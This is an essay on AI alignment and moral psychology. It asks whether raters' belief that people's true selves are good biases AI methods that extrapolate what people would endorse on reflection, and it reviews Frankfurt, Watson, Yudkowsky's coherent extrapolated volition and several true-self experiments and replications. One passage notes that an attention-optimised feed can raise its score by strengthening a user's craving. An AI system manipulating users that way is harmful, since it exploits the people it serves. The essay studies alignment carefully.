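# Do folk beliefs about the true self bias AI methods that extrapolate endorsed values?

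## What does it mean to align an AI with the values people would endorse on reflection?

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act reliably in line with the values of one or more people. Proposals for alignment differ over what an AI should treat as evidence of those values. Many use what people choose or ask for, while others use what people would approve of after thinking it over, with better information and more time than they have now. The second kind of proposal needs a person or machine to judge what someone would approve of, and psychologists have found that people who make such judgements tend to attribute their own idea of the good to the person they are judging.

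Ruth is lying in bed at one in the morning, watching short videos on her phone. She has to be up at six. She wants to watch the next clip, but she also wants to put the phone down, and she wishes she didn't want to keep watching.

An AI system that picks her videos could go by her choice, which is to keep watching. It could also go by her stated preference, which is what she answers when the app asks her. Her answer depends a good deal on when it asks. At one in the morning she may tap a button for more of the same, and at breakfast she may set a bedtime reminder. Her wish to be free of the craving is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about one of her own desires. If she thinks about her evenings on Sunday and decides that she stands by that wish, her approval is a reflective endorsement. If someone instead predicts what she would decide given more time, or given facts she lacks about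 how short nights affect her, the prediction is an extrapolation.

Nothing so far settles what Ruth would decide. If she has two small children and the hour after midnight is the only one she has to herself, she might think carefully and decide to keep it.

### Why choices were not enough

Most methods for teaching an AI what people want start from their choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace this habit to economics, where a person's "revealed preferences" are those inferred from their choices. They note that many papers on recommender systems, for example, aim to show users the items they are most likely to engage with, and presume that users find those items most rewarding. On that presumption, if someone watches a clip to the end at one in the morning, that counts as evidence that they would find more clips rewarding at that hour.

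Researchers know that people slip, so the usual model allows for noise. It gives the probability that a person makes choice $c$ as

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

where $U$ is the utility of the outcome to the person, $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she approaches perfect consistency.

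Now suppose Ruth takes the next clip nine times out of ten. Dividing the two probabilities gives $\exp(\beta(U_{clip} - U_{stop})) = 9$, so the clip's utility is higher than that of stopping by $\ln 9 / \beta$, or about $2.2/\beta$. Changing $\beta$ changes the size of the gap, but the clip has the higher utility for any positive $\beta$. Under this model, the one night in ten when she stops can count as a mistake, but the nine when she takes the clip cannot.

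A negative $\beta$ describes a person who reliably acts against her own preferences, and the same nine choices would then show that Ruth prefers to stop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour cannot rule out such readings, even for a learner that favours simpler explanations. Deciding between "she likes the clips" and "she keeps doing what she doesn't want" therefore requires an assumption about what Ruth really wants.

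Besides acting on impulse, people choose in ignorance, as when someone orders a dish without knowing that it contains nuts she is allergic to. Other parties can also shape people's choices. A feed rewarded for holding Ruth's attention can raise its score by serving her craving or by making it stronger. Asking her what she wants helps with impulse, at least if one asks at breakfast. It helps less with ignorance and outside influence, because a person who lacks a fact will leave it out of her answer too, and a person influenced by a product may sincerely report the wants it gave her. So it was natural to look to what people would stand by after reflection, rather than to their choices or answers.

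### Wanting and valuing

Philosophers had already asked which of a person's wants are most her own. Harry Frankfurt gave an influential answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). He imagined two drug addicts with the same physiology, both of whom always give in to their cravings. One hates his addiction and fights it. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. Because the unwilling addict has sided against his craving, he can sensibly say that it is a force other than his own.

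Frankfurt cared about whether a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them, which he called a second-order volition. Wanting to have the desire isn't enough. A doctor might want to feel the craving for a drug, so as to understand her patients, without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt put no moral condition on second-order volitions, and he allowed in a footnote that a person may form them capriciously and from a standpoint that has nothing to do with morality. He also described a willing addict who endorses his addiction as fully as the unwilling addict rejects his, since he is delighted with his condition and would take steps to renew the craving if it faded.

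Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, thought Frankfurt was wrong to give second-order desires special authority, since they are just more desires. If a person can be indifferent to which of her cravings wins, she can be indifferent to which of her second-order desires wins, and adding third-order desires only adds more competitors. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson added that the conditioned citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World* might well have second-order volitions that work perfectly, because manipulation can shape those too.

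Watson's own distinction is between desiring a thing and valuing it, which means judging it good. A squash player who is losing badly may have an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without attaching any value to doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would articulate "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. The moment must be cool because some desires affect a person's judgement for as long as they last. At one in the morning, Ruth may sincerely think the next clip worth watching, but think otherwise before and after.

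Watson also stated that the content of a desire does not show whether a value lies behind it. Someone with a puritan upbringing may feel guilty about sex and yet judge sexual pleasure worth pursuing. Her judgement then supports the appetite, and the inhibition is left over from her upbringing. An onlooker who judged her desires by their respectability would wrongly conclude that the inhibition reflects her values and the appetite does not.

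David Lewis stayed closer to Frankfurt, holding that valuing "is just desiring to desire" (quoted in Jahn and Beck, 2023, *Do you believe in Deep Down?*). *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999) builds on this idea to argue that values are exactly those things that we would be inclined to value if our conditions for judging them were ideal. Lewis listed the questions this definition leaves open, including which conditions count as ideal and who "we" are. Anyone who wants a machine to extrapolate human values has to answer both.

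Michael Smith took valuing something to be, roughly, believing that one has reason to act in certain ways towards it. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), he compared people who defended Leningrad in the war with people who fight for justice. The citizens could cheerfully admit that they loved Leningrad because they grew up there. A defender of justice who could give only that kind of reason would have grounds for panic, Smith thought, because moral beliefs seem to call for reasons that would persuade any rational creature. If he is right, reflection on moral questions can correct a person's values as well as uncover them. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith rejects his 1994 book's account of what opens our most basic desires to rational criticism.

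These differences affect what an AI would do. Suppose Ruth wishes she didn't want the clips, but only because her mother taught her that idle hours are sinful. Suppose also that in a calm moment she judges the hour well spent. An AI that served her second-order desires would help her stop, while one that served her values in Watson's sense would leave her alone.

Jahn and Beck also distinguish two accounts of valuing. On the surface account, to value something is to have the right dispositions to act, feel and deliberate. On the layer account, valuing is an underlying mental state that causes those dispositions. Their example is Barak, who has become so depressed that he no longer makes any effort for his partner Abby or responds to her ups and downs, yet sincerely says that he values their partnership. The layer account allows that he still does, which seems humane and may be true of him.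 But it also makes it easy for an onlooker to attribute values to people on thin evidence, since on this account someone can hold a value that barely shows in their conduct.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to make endorsement the target of an AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Writing for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humankind would wish for under improved conditions. (The name has since spread to the idealised wants of a single person, as LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes.) He gave the conditions in a sentence that he called poetic, and then explained it a clause at a time, mostly through a man named Fred. Humankind's extrapolated volition is what we would wish if we:

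- "knew more". Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Had he known, he would have asked for B, so handing him A does not help him.
- "thought faster". Someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week's thought he would see a simpler way and prefer it. Yudkowsky stretched the phrase to cover thinking smarter as well.
- "were more the people we wished we were". Everyone has parts that they would change if they could, and the extrapolation takes the change into account.
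- "had grown up farther together". The extrapolation should not model a person who makes up her mind alone in a padded cell. It should include the influence people have on one another, and Yudkowsky specifically wanted the social forces "contributing to niceness".

The remaining clauses govern what the AI does with the results:

- It acts where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". Where the future course of human wishes is unpredictable, it leaves options open and waits.
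- It acts where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". This is not a majority vote. A weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.
- It extrapolates "as we wish that extrapolated", so that only those desires count which a person would want to have counted.
- It interprets "as we wish that interpreted", which Yudkowsky took to mean that the procedure may rewrite or replace itself.

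"Knew more" and "thought faster" improve Fred's information and reasoning. They may change what he wants, perhaps by a lot, but whoever runs the extrapolation doesn't need a view about what sort of man Fred would like to be. "More the people we wished we were" is different in kind because it makes Fred's ideal self part of the target. Whoever applies it has to know which traits he would keep and which he would shed. The clause about extrapolating "as we wish" is somewhat similar, since it lets Fred strike out desires he disowns.

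Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with Fred, who decides to kill Steve and says he must because Steve hurts people. We look inside Fred's mind and find that he simply hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. We also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes to outgrow hatred altogether, that this hope would deepen over the years, and that he would be horrified at the plan if he hated less. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The conclusion is persuasive, and it rests on facts about Fred. But most readers would want to reach it anyway, so the example can't show whether they are following those facts or their own view of murder.

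A variant of the case keeps the psychology but changes the moral content. Fred's family is in a blood feud, and he believes that pity never excuses a man from avenging his brother. He hopes to outgrow pity altogether, and this hope would deepen over the years. If he felt less pity, he would be ashamed of having spared Steve. The clause, applied consistently, now removes his pity. Few people would find it as natural to say that the real Fred wants Steve dead. Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to favour the better side of people. He wrote that it "seeks out the light in human nature", but immediately added that he was not sure about this part. Whether people's considered values would be good, or even agree with one another, is a separate dispute.

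Yudkowsky was more confident that it is dangerous for people to extrapolate one another's volition. He wrote that a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because we extrapolate too unreliably and are too eager to run other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky thought different precautions apply to a superintelligence, which he imagined working from something like a complete readout of a person's brain, but nobody has such a readout. The idea of endorsement on reflection is now used in ordinary AI development, including in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, where the extrapolating is done by people with roughly a friend's abilities, or by models that learned from them.

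### Whose endorsement?

So someone or something, here called the observer, has to judge what Ruth would endorse. The observer may be a designer who writes an instruction, a paid rater who compares two answers, a user, or the AI model itself. It seems to be common for observers to believe that each person has a true self, a deepest and most essential part that differs from the surface self learned from society, and that this true self is morally good by the observer's own standard. An observer who believes this, and who thinks that late-night scrolling is a waste of a life, will find it obvious that deep down Ruth wants to sleep. If that judgment then enters an AI system as a fact about Ruth, the system will act on the observer's values while treating them as hers.

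The mistake is easy to miss because the phrase "what Ruth would endorse" can refer to any of three things. Actual endorsement is what Ruth does approve of once she has thought about it. What she would approve of with more knowledge or time belongs on the same side of the line, since it too is a fact about Ruth, though a harder one to get at. Attributed endorsement is what an observer believes she would approve of. Ideal endorsement is what it would be good for her to approve of. (This is not the "ideal self" in Yudkowsky's clause. That is the person Ruth wishes to be, and she may wish to be someone who can manage on four hours' sleep.)

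Suppose Ruth spends her Sunday reflecting and decides to keep the hour. Her sister is certain Ruth would want to give it up, and her doctor thinks giving it up would be better for her. The doctor may well be right, which is a reason to tell Ruth about the effects of short sleep, and that might change her mind. But it isn't evidence that she already agrees. The sister is wrong about what Ruth wants, perhaps because she shares the doctor's opinion and has mistaken it for Ruth's.

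Like the sister, an AI developer will often have only evidence of what others think a person would endorse. An endorsement signal is any data about what people endorse, or what others think they endorse, that developers use to train, instruct or evaluate an AI. When a rater marks the response that "the user would want on reflection", the mark records attributed endorsement. A model trained on many such marks learns how raters picture the user, and more marks from the same raters will not correct an error those raters share.

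## What do people believe about the true self?

Raters would all make the same mistake about Ruth if they started from the same assumption about people. One such assumption is that everyone's true self is good (the "good-true-self belief"). *The True Self* (Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, 2017) illustrates this belief with Ebenezer Scrooge. He is a miser for nearly all of *A Christmas Carol* and generous only at the end, yet readers conclude that the generous man is the real one. If a generous man turned miserly in old age, few people would say that the miser was his true self.

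### People who change for better or worse

In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) built an experiment around this contrast. In their first study, 130 people read twelve short stories, each about someone whose behavior or beliefs had changed. The researchers asked them to imagine a person "different from you in almost every way", presumably to stop them from picturing themselves. Four of the characters changed for the better, four for the worse, and four in ways with no obvious moral value, such as their taste in pets. Each moral story had two versions, so some participants read about a deadbeat father who became loving, and the rest read about a loving father who became a deadbeat.

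Participants then attributed the change to the person's true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect of his being"), his surface self ("the things that he learned from society or others") or neither. They also rated, on a nine-point scale, how true he was now being to the deepest parts of himself. On both measures, they linked improvement to the true self more than they linked decline to it. This is a valence asymmetry, a difference in judgement that appears when only the moral goodness or badness of a case changes.

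Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated this study and the next one with 803 Americans. They kept the stories but removed names, gender and ethnicity, so the father is described only as a parent. The work was a registered report, which means reviewers accepted the plan before the data existed, as Chambers (2025) confirmed in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*. Lee and Feldman compared the old and new results using partial eta squared. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the variation in people's answers associated with one factor, after setting aside the variation associated with the study's other factors. Brackets below show 95% confidence intervals.

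| Effect | Newman and colleagues | Lee and Feldman |
|---|---|---|
| Good, bad or neutral change (forced choice) | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.51) | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.23) |
| Good, bad or neutral change (scale) | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.25) |
| Observer's politics combined with the political direction of the change | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.11) | 0.35 (0.29 to 0.41) |

The effects in the first two rows shrank. Lee and Feldman had expected this because the original estimates were very large and came from a small sample. But those rows include the neutral changes. When Lee and Feldman compared good changes directly with bad ones, the difference was slightly larger than the original on the forced choice and about twice as large on the scale. So the asymmetry is real, and it may be no weaker than Newman and colleagues thought.

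Participants' beliefs are easy to overstate, however. In the replication, they attributed 68% of the good changes to the true self, 54% of the bad ones and just over a third of the neutral ones. Strohminger and colleagues had written of other people that "we are unwilling to see them as bad deep down", which is hard to reconcile with the 54%. People also don't seem to think that bad changes belong especially to the surface self. When Lee and Feldman asked participants to rate the two selves separately from 0 to 100, good changes scored higher than bad ones on the true self (68 against 55), but both scored a little over 47 on the surface self. The forced choice obscures this because anyone who rejects "true self" has to pick something else.

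The results also varied between stories in ways that moral goodness doesn't predict. Participants gave alcoholism the mildest moral ratings of the eight moral stories, in both directions, yet it produced the largest asymmetry on the nine-point scale. In the forced choice about the boss, 59% of participants attributed the change for the worse to the true self and only 44% attributed the change for the better to it, the reverse of the usual pattern. For one of the neutral pairs, city and country, the direction of the change mattered about as much as it did for the dishonest businessman, and more than it did for the parent.

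The alcoholism result is a reason to doubt that the first study shows bias. Many people think of a craving for drink as a force that takes hold of someone, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict described his own craving. They may also think that people who reform have usually decided to, while people who change for the worse have usually done so partly because of debt, drink or bad company. Someone with those beliefs would connect good changes with the true self more often than bad ones, without assuming that everyone is good underneath. The stories gave no motives, so participants could guess at them in this way, and some of Lee and Feldman's participants complained that the motives were missing.

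### Observers with different politics

The second study by Newman and colleagues largely avoids this problem, because it compares different observers judging the same changes. Its 201 participants read eight stories. In four, the person changed in a way that conservatives tend to like, for example from atheism to religion, or from promiscuity to monogamy. In the other four, the change suited liberals, for example from denying global warming to supporting the environment. Autostraddle's *Philosopher Unsure If The True Self Is Gay* quotes a story of the liberal kind, in which Ralph ends up in a job that pays little and benefits others. Participants rated how much they agreed that "there was always something deep within Ralph" calling him to stop putting money first, and that this true self then emerged.

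In the replication, liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.11 on a nine-point scale and the conservative changes 4.89. Conservatives gave the conservative changes 6.63 and the liberal ones 5.57. Independents rated the two almost equally (5.75 for the liberal changes and 5.64 for the conservative ones). Lee and Feldman asked about politics only at the end, so the question could not have primed people to answer as members of a party.

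This effect rose from 0.04 to 0.35, which is surprising because the first study's effects got smaller. One possible reason is that the original study made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative", including moderates who didn't really fit either label. Lee and Feldman also offered "independent" and "other", and 171 people chose one of those. But leaving those people out of the comparison can't explain the larger figure, because an analysis of all 803 participants on a seven-point political scale gave 0.34. Growing political hostility in the United States may have contributed, though that can't be tested with either study's data. The replication had four times as many participants and is the better guide to the size of the effect.

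Most of the disagreement was about the conservative changes. Their average rating fell by 2.7 points, from 7.03 among the extremely conservative to 4.34 among the extremely liberal. Ratings of the liberal changes rose by only 0.7 over the same range. The liberal list included a greedy person who became generous and a person who stopped vandalising abortion clinics, and many conservatives would approve of both.

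Disagreement about facts may explain part of the split. One of the conservative changes was from homosexuality to heterosexuality. Someone who thinks sexual orientation is fixed early in life has a reason to doubt that a heterosexual true self "emerged", whether or not they think homosexuality is wrong. Liberals and conservatives may well differ on whether orientation is fixed early. It's harder to find a similar explanation for patriotism.

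Another possibility is that people base their judgments of the true self on what their society approves of rather than on their own values. Lee and Feldman asked participants how far each change was in line with social norms. Changes that people saw as more normal got higher true-self ratings, but the correlations were weak, mostly between 0.07 and 0.21 in the first study and between 0.10 and 0.30 in the second. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation. On the forced choice, the correlation was close to zero. In the first study, people's moral ratings also correlated with perceived norms at 0.40 to 0.70 for most stories, so a small link between norms and the true self would appear even if people consulted only their own morals. The positive correlation is still a little surprising, because the surface self was supposed to be the part that a person learned from society,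 and one might have expected people to find the true self in those who defy convention.

### When belief and desire conflict

The people in these stories have almost no inner life. The third study gives its character both a considered belief and a feeling that opposes it. Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, describes a real case of this sort that Joshua Knobe has discussed. Mark Pierpont felt sexual urges towards men and disapproved of those urges, as his church had taught him to. According to Knobe, the public tends to favour the view that the urges show who he really is and the disapproval is only something he learned. Most philosophers have instead looked to a person's deeply held commitments, which would mean that Pierpont's disapproval shows who he really is.

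The third study in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) tested these views. Some participants read about a man who felt strong distaste for anyone who engaged in homosexual behaviour, but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who strongly desired to sleep with other men, but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. All participants then said whether the man's belief was part of his true self.

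Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief belonged to the true self and the condemning one did not, and conservatives tended to say the reverse. If people located the true self in reflection, they should have said yes for both men, and if they located it in feeling, no for both. On this question, then, people's answers depended less on whether the man had reached his view by reflection than on whether they agreed with it. A similar pattern appears when people judge what someone values.

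The two men are nearly mirror cases (pairs with the same psychological facts and opposite moral content), but distaste for other people's behaviour is a different kind of feeling from sexual desire. A liberal could reasonably think that sexual desire is a deeper part of a person than distaste, and so find it easier to dismiss a belief that conflicts with desire. Conservatives' answers are harder to explain this way, because they would have to think that distaste is deeper than desire.

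Strohminger and colleagues also report that many participants who read about the man with the accepting belief and the feeling of distaste thought both were part of his true self. This matters because an AI that has to act on one of two conflicting attitudes must choose between them, even when some observers don't. Lee and Feldman left the third study out of their replication, partly because American opinion on its subject was sensitive and changing fast, so its results have less support than those of the first two.

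### Why people might think that essences are good

People also connect morality with identity in experiments that never mention a "true self". Strohminger and Nichols (2014) found that people think changes to someone's moral capacities would make them more like a different person than changes to their perception, memory, preferences or other parts of their personality. Feldman and Wong (2025) replicated the result in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*. According to Strohminger and colleagues, relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, which mainly disrupts moral capacities, saw more change "deep down" in the patient than relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease, which mainly affects memory.

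In this sense, cruelty is as much a moral trait as kindness. In Lee and Feldman's forced-choice results, participants attributed both good and bad moral changes to the true self more often than neutral ones. They also attributed good changes to it more often than bad ones, and only this second difference needs a special explanation.

The leading explanation is psychological essentialism, the tendency to think that a deeper, unobservable property makes a thing what it is. Psychologists first used the idea to explain how people think about natural kinds such as tigers and water. *The essence of essentialism* (Newman and Knobe, 2019) describes how researchers later found signs of similar thinking about scientists and Christians. On this explanation, people treat the true self as an individual's essence, and they believe it is good because they tend to see essences in general as good.

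The best evidence for it comes from things that have no self. *Normative Judgments and Individual Essence* (De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues, 2016) found that people are more likely to judge that something is still the same thing when its features improve than when they deteriorate. The effect held for nations, rock bands, universities, conferences and scientific papers. On this pattern, people would be more likely to say that the old nation is gone if it becomes corrupt than if it becomes more just. What counted as an improvement depended on the participant's own norms. When De Freitas and colleagues directly changed people's beliefs about a thing's essence, their judgements of identity changed too, which is evidence that the beliefs cause the judgements.

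These results count against the idea that people believe in good true selves because the belief is comforting. Thinking that all conferences are good deep down seems unlikely to comfort anyone. Strohminger and colleagues made a second argument against this idea. Wishful thinking usually favours oneself, but in the studies they reviewed, people saw others' true selves as good too, with no sign of the usual gap between self and others.

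Lee and Feldman's results weaken that second argument. They asked participants directly to rate how morally good and how morally bad the true self is, on scales from 0 to 100. On average, people rated their own true selves 83 for good and 15 for bad, and the average person's true self 72 for good and 27 for bad. So people think well of others' true selves, but better of their own. Essentialism could explain the 72, while self-flattery might explain the 11 extra points people gave themselves.

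Answers to the same questions poorly predicted how people judged the stories. The correlation between thinking that the average person's true self is good and attributing good changes to it was at most 0.28. A developer would therefore learn little about which raters are unbiased by asking them whether people are good deep down.

Essentialism by itself doesn't explain why essences should be good. One suggestion is that people identify a thing's essence with its purpose. Rose and Nichols (2019), in *Teleological Essentialism*, argue that people think the essence of a bee, for example, is making honey rather than having bee DNA. If the essence of a scientific paper is its purpose, then a paper that serves that purpose better is more fully a paper. Strohminger and colleagues suggest that people may likewise regard morality as the purpose of human beings. But Neufeld (2021), in *Against Teleological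 Essentialism*, argues that ordinary essentialism predicts the same results Rose and Nichols found, because participants could be treating honey-making as a sign that an animal has the insides of a bee.

Strohminger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows why people see the true self as *morally* good rather than talented or beautiful. Besides purpose, they suggest that people may track one another's moral traits closely because social bonds depend on them. Newer evidence casts doubt on whether morality is special. Across four preregistered studies with 2,911 participants, *People can find their true selves outside moral pursuits* reports no difference in true-self judgements between someone who loses a moral quality and someone who loses an aesthetic one. In some direct comparisons, participants thought that a life devoted to beauty brought a person closer to the true self than a life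 of moral excellence, partly because it seemed less bound by rules. Perhaps people attribute to the true self whatever they value, and morality has looked special because researchers mostly asked about it. That would still not explain the reversed result in the boss case.

Strohminger and colleagues themselves don't think the true self exists. They call it a "hopeful phantasm" because what counts as part of it depends on the observer, and because people keep believing in someone's hidden goodness even when all the available evidence is against it. Even if there is no true self, the question of whether Ruth would keep her hour of videos after a week's thought still has an answer.

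### A shared tilt and a political split

If an AI developer collected judgements like these, the harm would depend on whether the observers agreed about what is good. Where they disagree, the average depends on which observers the developer recruits. Across Lee and Feldman's whole sample, the liberal changes averaged 5.88 and the conservative ones 5.51. This gap is weak evidence that most people see the true self as slightly liberal, because the sample contained 414 liberals and only 218 conservatives. Giving the two groups equal weight, and leaving out everyone else, reduces the gap from 0.37 points to 0.08. If the numbers of liberals and conservatives had been swapped, the conservative changes would have averaged about 6.03 and the liberal ones about 5.76.

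A developer could notice a split of that kind because the raters would contradict one another. Bias in judging the first study's changes would be harder to notice. On a moral scale from −100 to 100, participants in the replication gave every improvement an average of at least 67 and every decline an average of −51 or lower. Raters who agree that much about what is good will tend to agree about the true self too, and a developer could easily mistake their agreement for accuracy. Balancing the raters by party would not remove this bias. To detect it, the developer would have to compare the raters' answers on mirror cases or ask the people being judged.

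## Is the belief shared across cultures, temperaments and group lines?

Nearly all the participants so far were Americans answering questionnaires. If the belief that people are good deep down is particular to Americans, or to cheerful people, a developer might avoid that problem by recruiting a wider range of raters. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues tested both possibilities in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes* (2018).

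### People who think badly of others

They began with temperament, measuring misanthropy in 280 Americans with five statements such as "If you do not watch yourself, people will take advantage of you." Each participant also read six of the stories about people who had changed, either all for the better or all for the worse. Some participants gave the nine-point true-self rating from Newman and colleagues' first study, while others predicted whether the person would go back to his old behaviour.

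The more misanthropic participants were, the more they expected a reformed character to relapse. But their misanthropy scores made no detectable difference to their true-self ratings. Even the most misanthropic, who scored above 5 out of 7, gave average true-self ratings of 5.92 for improvements and 4.10 for declines.

That last comparison rests on only 39 people. The published statistics imply that their answers are compatible with a gap of about 0.6 to 3.0 points, so misanthropes could hold the belief noticeably more weakly or more strongly than others. De Freitas and colleagues also overstate the result when they conclude that these participants think humans are "fundamentally good deep down", because the average of 5.92 is less than a point above the middle of the scale. The participants seem to think only that kindness is closer to a person's core than cruelty is, which is enough to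 produce the asymmetry.

A second experiment, with another 280 Americans, tested the belief without using the words "true self". In one version, a professional assassin named John concludes that he should give up killing, but the next day the money tempts him and he kills again. In the other version he concludes that he should carry on, but the next day the feeling that killing is wrong gets the better of him and he looks for peaceful work. Both men act against their considered decision, yet people tend to see more weakness of will in the one who kills. The 29 most misanthropic participants did too, by 6.31 to 2.46 on a seven-point scale. (The paper labels these averages ambiguously, but its conclusion fits only this reading.)

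In earlier American work, judgements about the true self statistically accounted for this difference. But "weak" is also a criticism, and people may be reluctant to criticise a man for not committing murder. The large gap is therefore a poor measure of how strongly people believe that the true self is good.

Together, the experiments show that someone can have a low opinion of what people will do and a higher opinion of who they really are. So a rater could be good at forecasting behaviour and still be biased about what people endorse. He might correctly predict that Ruth will watch clips at one in the morning all next month, and still be certain, without evidence, that deep down she'd rather be asleep.

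Misanthropy is only one trait, as De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge, and belief in pure evil might matter more. PsyPost's *New psychology research provides insight into the nature of extraordinary altruism* describes a study of altruistic kidney donors, who were less inclined than other people to think that evildoers are evil in their essence, "like a stain on their souls". People who do think so reject, in principle, the good-true-self belief for at least some people. It is less clear whether they would judge the stories differently, since Lee and Feldman found that people's stated opinions about the true self were a poor guide to their judgements of particular cases. Age doesn't seem to matter much, as Lee and Feldman cite a study by Lefebvre and Krettenauer that found the usual tendency across age groups.

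### Four countries

Cultural psychologists often contrast independent cultures, where people define themselves by their private traits, with interdependent ones, where they define themselves more by their relationships. If belief in a good true self were a product of American individualism, it should be weaker in interdependent countries. De Freitas and colleagues therefore repeated the original American study in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. These countries also differ in religion and economic history. For example, Colombia is mostly Catholic, while many Singaporeans are Buddhists, whose religion teaches that there is no self independent of the universe.

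The team translated the stories into Spanish and Russian, then translated them back to check that the meaning had not changed. They gave the characters local names so that participants outside the United States wouldn't be judging foreigners. To check that the cultures differed, they asked each participant to complete twenty sentences beginning "I am". Coders who did not know the participant's country classified each answer as independent (such as "I am curious") or interdependent (such as "I am a daughter"). The interdependence score in the table is the share of interdependent answers minus the share of independent ones.

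| | United States | Colombia | Singapore | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants recruited | 133 | 266 | 170 | 143 |
| Failed the attention check | 14 | 62 | 68 | 17 |
| Left in the analysis | 119 | 204 | 102 | 126 |
| Interdependence score | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Good changes attributed to the true self (out of 4) | 2.51 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 2.15 |
| Rating of good changes (1 to 9) | 6.65 | 6.07 | 6.14 | 5.99 |

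In all four countries, participants attributed good changes to the true self more than bad or neutral ones. The gap between good and bad changes did not differ significantly by country, either on the forced choice ($p = 0.82$) or on the scale ($p = 0.78$). Russian participants showed the same pattern as the Americans even though they scored far higher on interdependence.

A high $p$-value means that these data gave little evidence of a difference between the gaps, but it doesn't prove that the gaps are equal. With 102 usable participants in Singapore, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. De Freitas and colleagues did not report an equivalence test, which would have shown how large a difference the data could rule out.

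The samples were also narrow. The Colombians, Singaporeans and Russians were all university students, with average ages between 21 and 25. The Americans were online workers with an average age of 36, so comparing them with the other samples also means comparing older people with students. In Singapore, 40% of the participants failed the attention check, and those who passed may have been unusually practised at answering questionnaires. The paper does not describe checking whether students in Bogotá or Tomsk thought the "good" changes were good. They probably did, since the stories concern things like treating ethnic minorities with respect, but this means the study tested the belief where moral disagreement was least likely.

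Americans attributed more of the good changes to the true self (63%) than Singaporeans (44%) or Colombians (42%) did. If the gap between good and bad changes was about the same in every country, Singaporeans and Colombians must also have attributed fewer of the bad changes to it. Perhaps they were less inclined to explain behaviour by a true self, but were still more likely to do so for good changes than for bad ones. De Freitas and colleagues made this comparison only after noticing the pattern in their results, so it needs to be tested on new data.

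Some researchers doubt the contrast the study was built on. *Beyond the 'East-West' Dichotomy* (Vignoles et al., 2016) reports that common questionnaires about independence and interdependence often fail to show the expected cultural differences, and that researchers have relied too heavily on comparing North Americans with East Asians. De Freitas and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using open-ended answers and including Colombia and Russia, but a single score can't capture all the ways people in these countries might think differently about the self.

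In a later study, *True-self-as-guide lay theory endorsement across five countries*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked 654 people in the United States, China, India, Singapore and South Korea whether following one's true self is the best way to make decisions. Agreement was high in all five countries, which makes it hard to argue that the idea of a true self is foreign to Asian participants. This doesn't show that they think other people's true selves are good, since someone could use her own true self as a guide and still suspect that other people's are bad.

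The belief may also differ in East Asia. PsyPost's *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* describes a meta-analysis covering 28 countries, in which people in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong were the most likely to see themselves as contradictory and constantly changing. Someone who expects a person to contain contradictions may feel less need to decide which side is the real one. De Freitas and colleagues did not test people in any of these five places.

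### Members of disliked groups

In the first experiment of *Deep down my enemy is good* (2018), Americans judged men with Arab-sounding names to have true selves as good as those of men with traditionally American names. Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara were testing whether people think well of strangers' true selves in general but make an exception for groups they fear. Pacific Standard's *Belief in a Noble ‘True Self’ May Help Heal Our Divisions* reports that they ran the experiment two months after the shootings in San Bernardino, California, when hostility to Arabs was likely to be high. The 613 participants read about the men's good or bad behaviour and judged whether it reflected the men's true selves.

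In a second experiment, with 759 Americans, thinking about the true self reduced participants' bias in favour of their own group. This was partly because it lowered their opinion of that group, perhaps by reminding them that it also had good and bad in it. In a third, 678 people divided a 50-cent bonus between the American Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent. They gave most of the money to the Red Cross, but gave the Red Crescent a larger share when they answered the question about the true self first.

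These results are encouraging about prejudice, though an Arab-sounding name in a short story is a weak test of hatred. They are less encouraging about how well people judge what others endorse, because observers apply their own standard of good. An American who thinks well of a stranger from another culture may do so by assuming that the stranger agrees with him deep down.

### The anthropologists' objections

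In 2017 the International Cognition and Culture Institute hosted an online discussion of the review by Strohminger and colleagues, which described the belief as stable across cultures. Several commentators thought that claim was premature.

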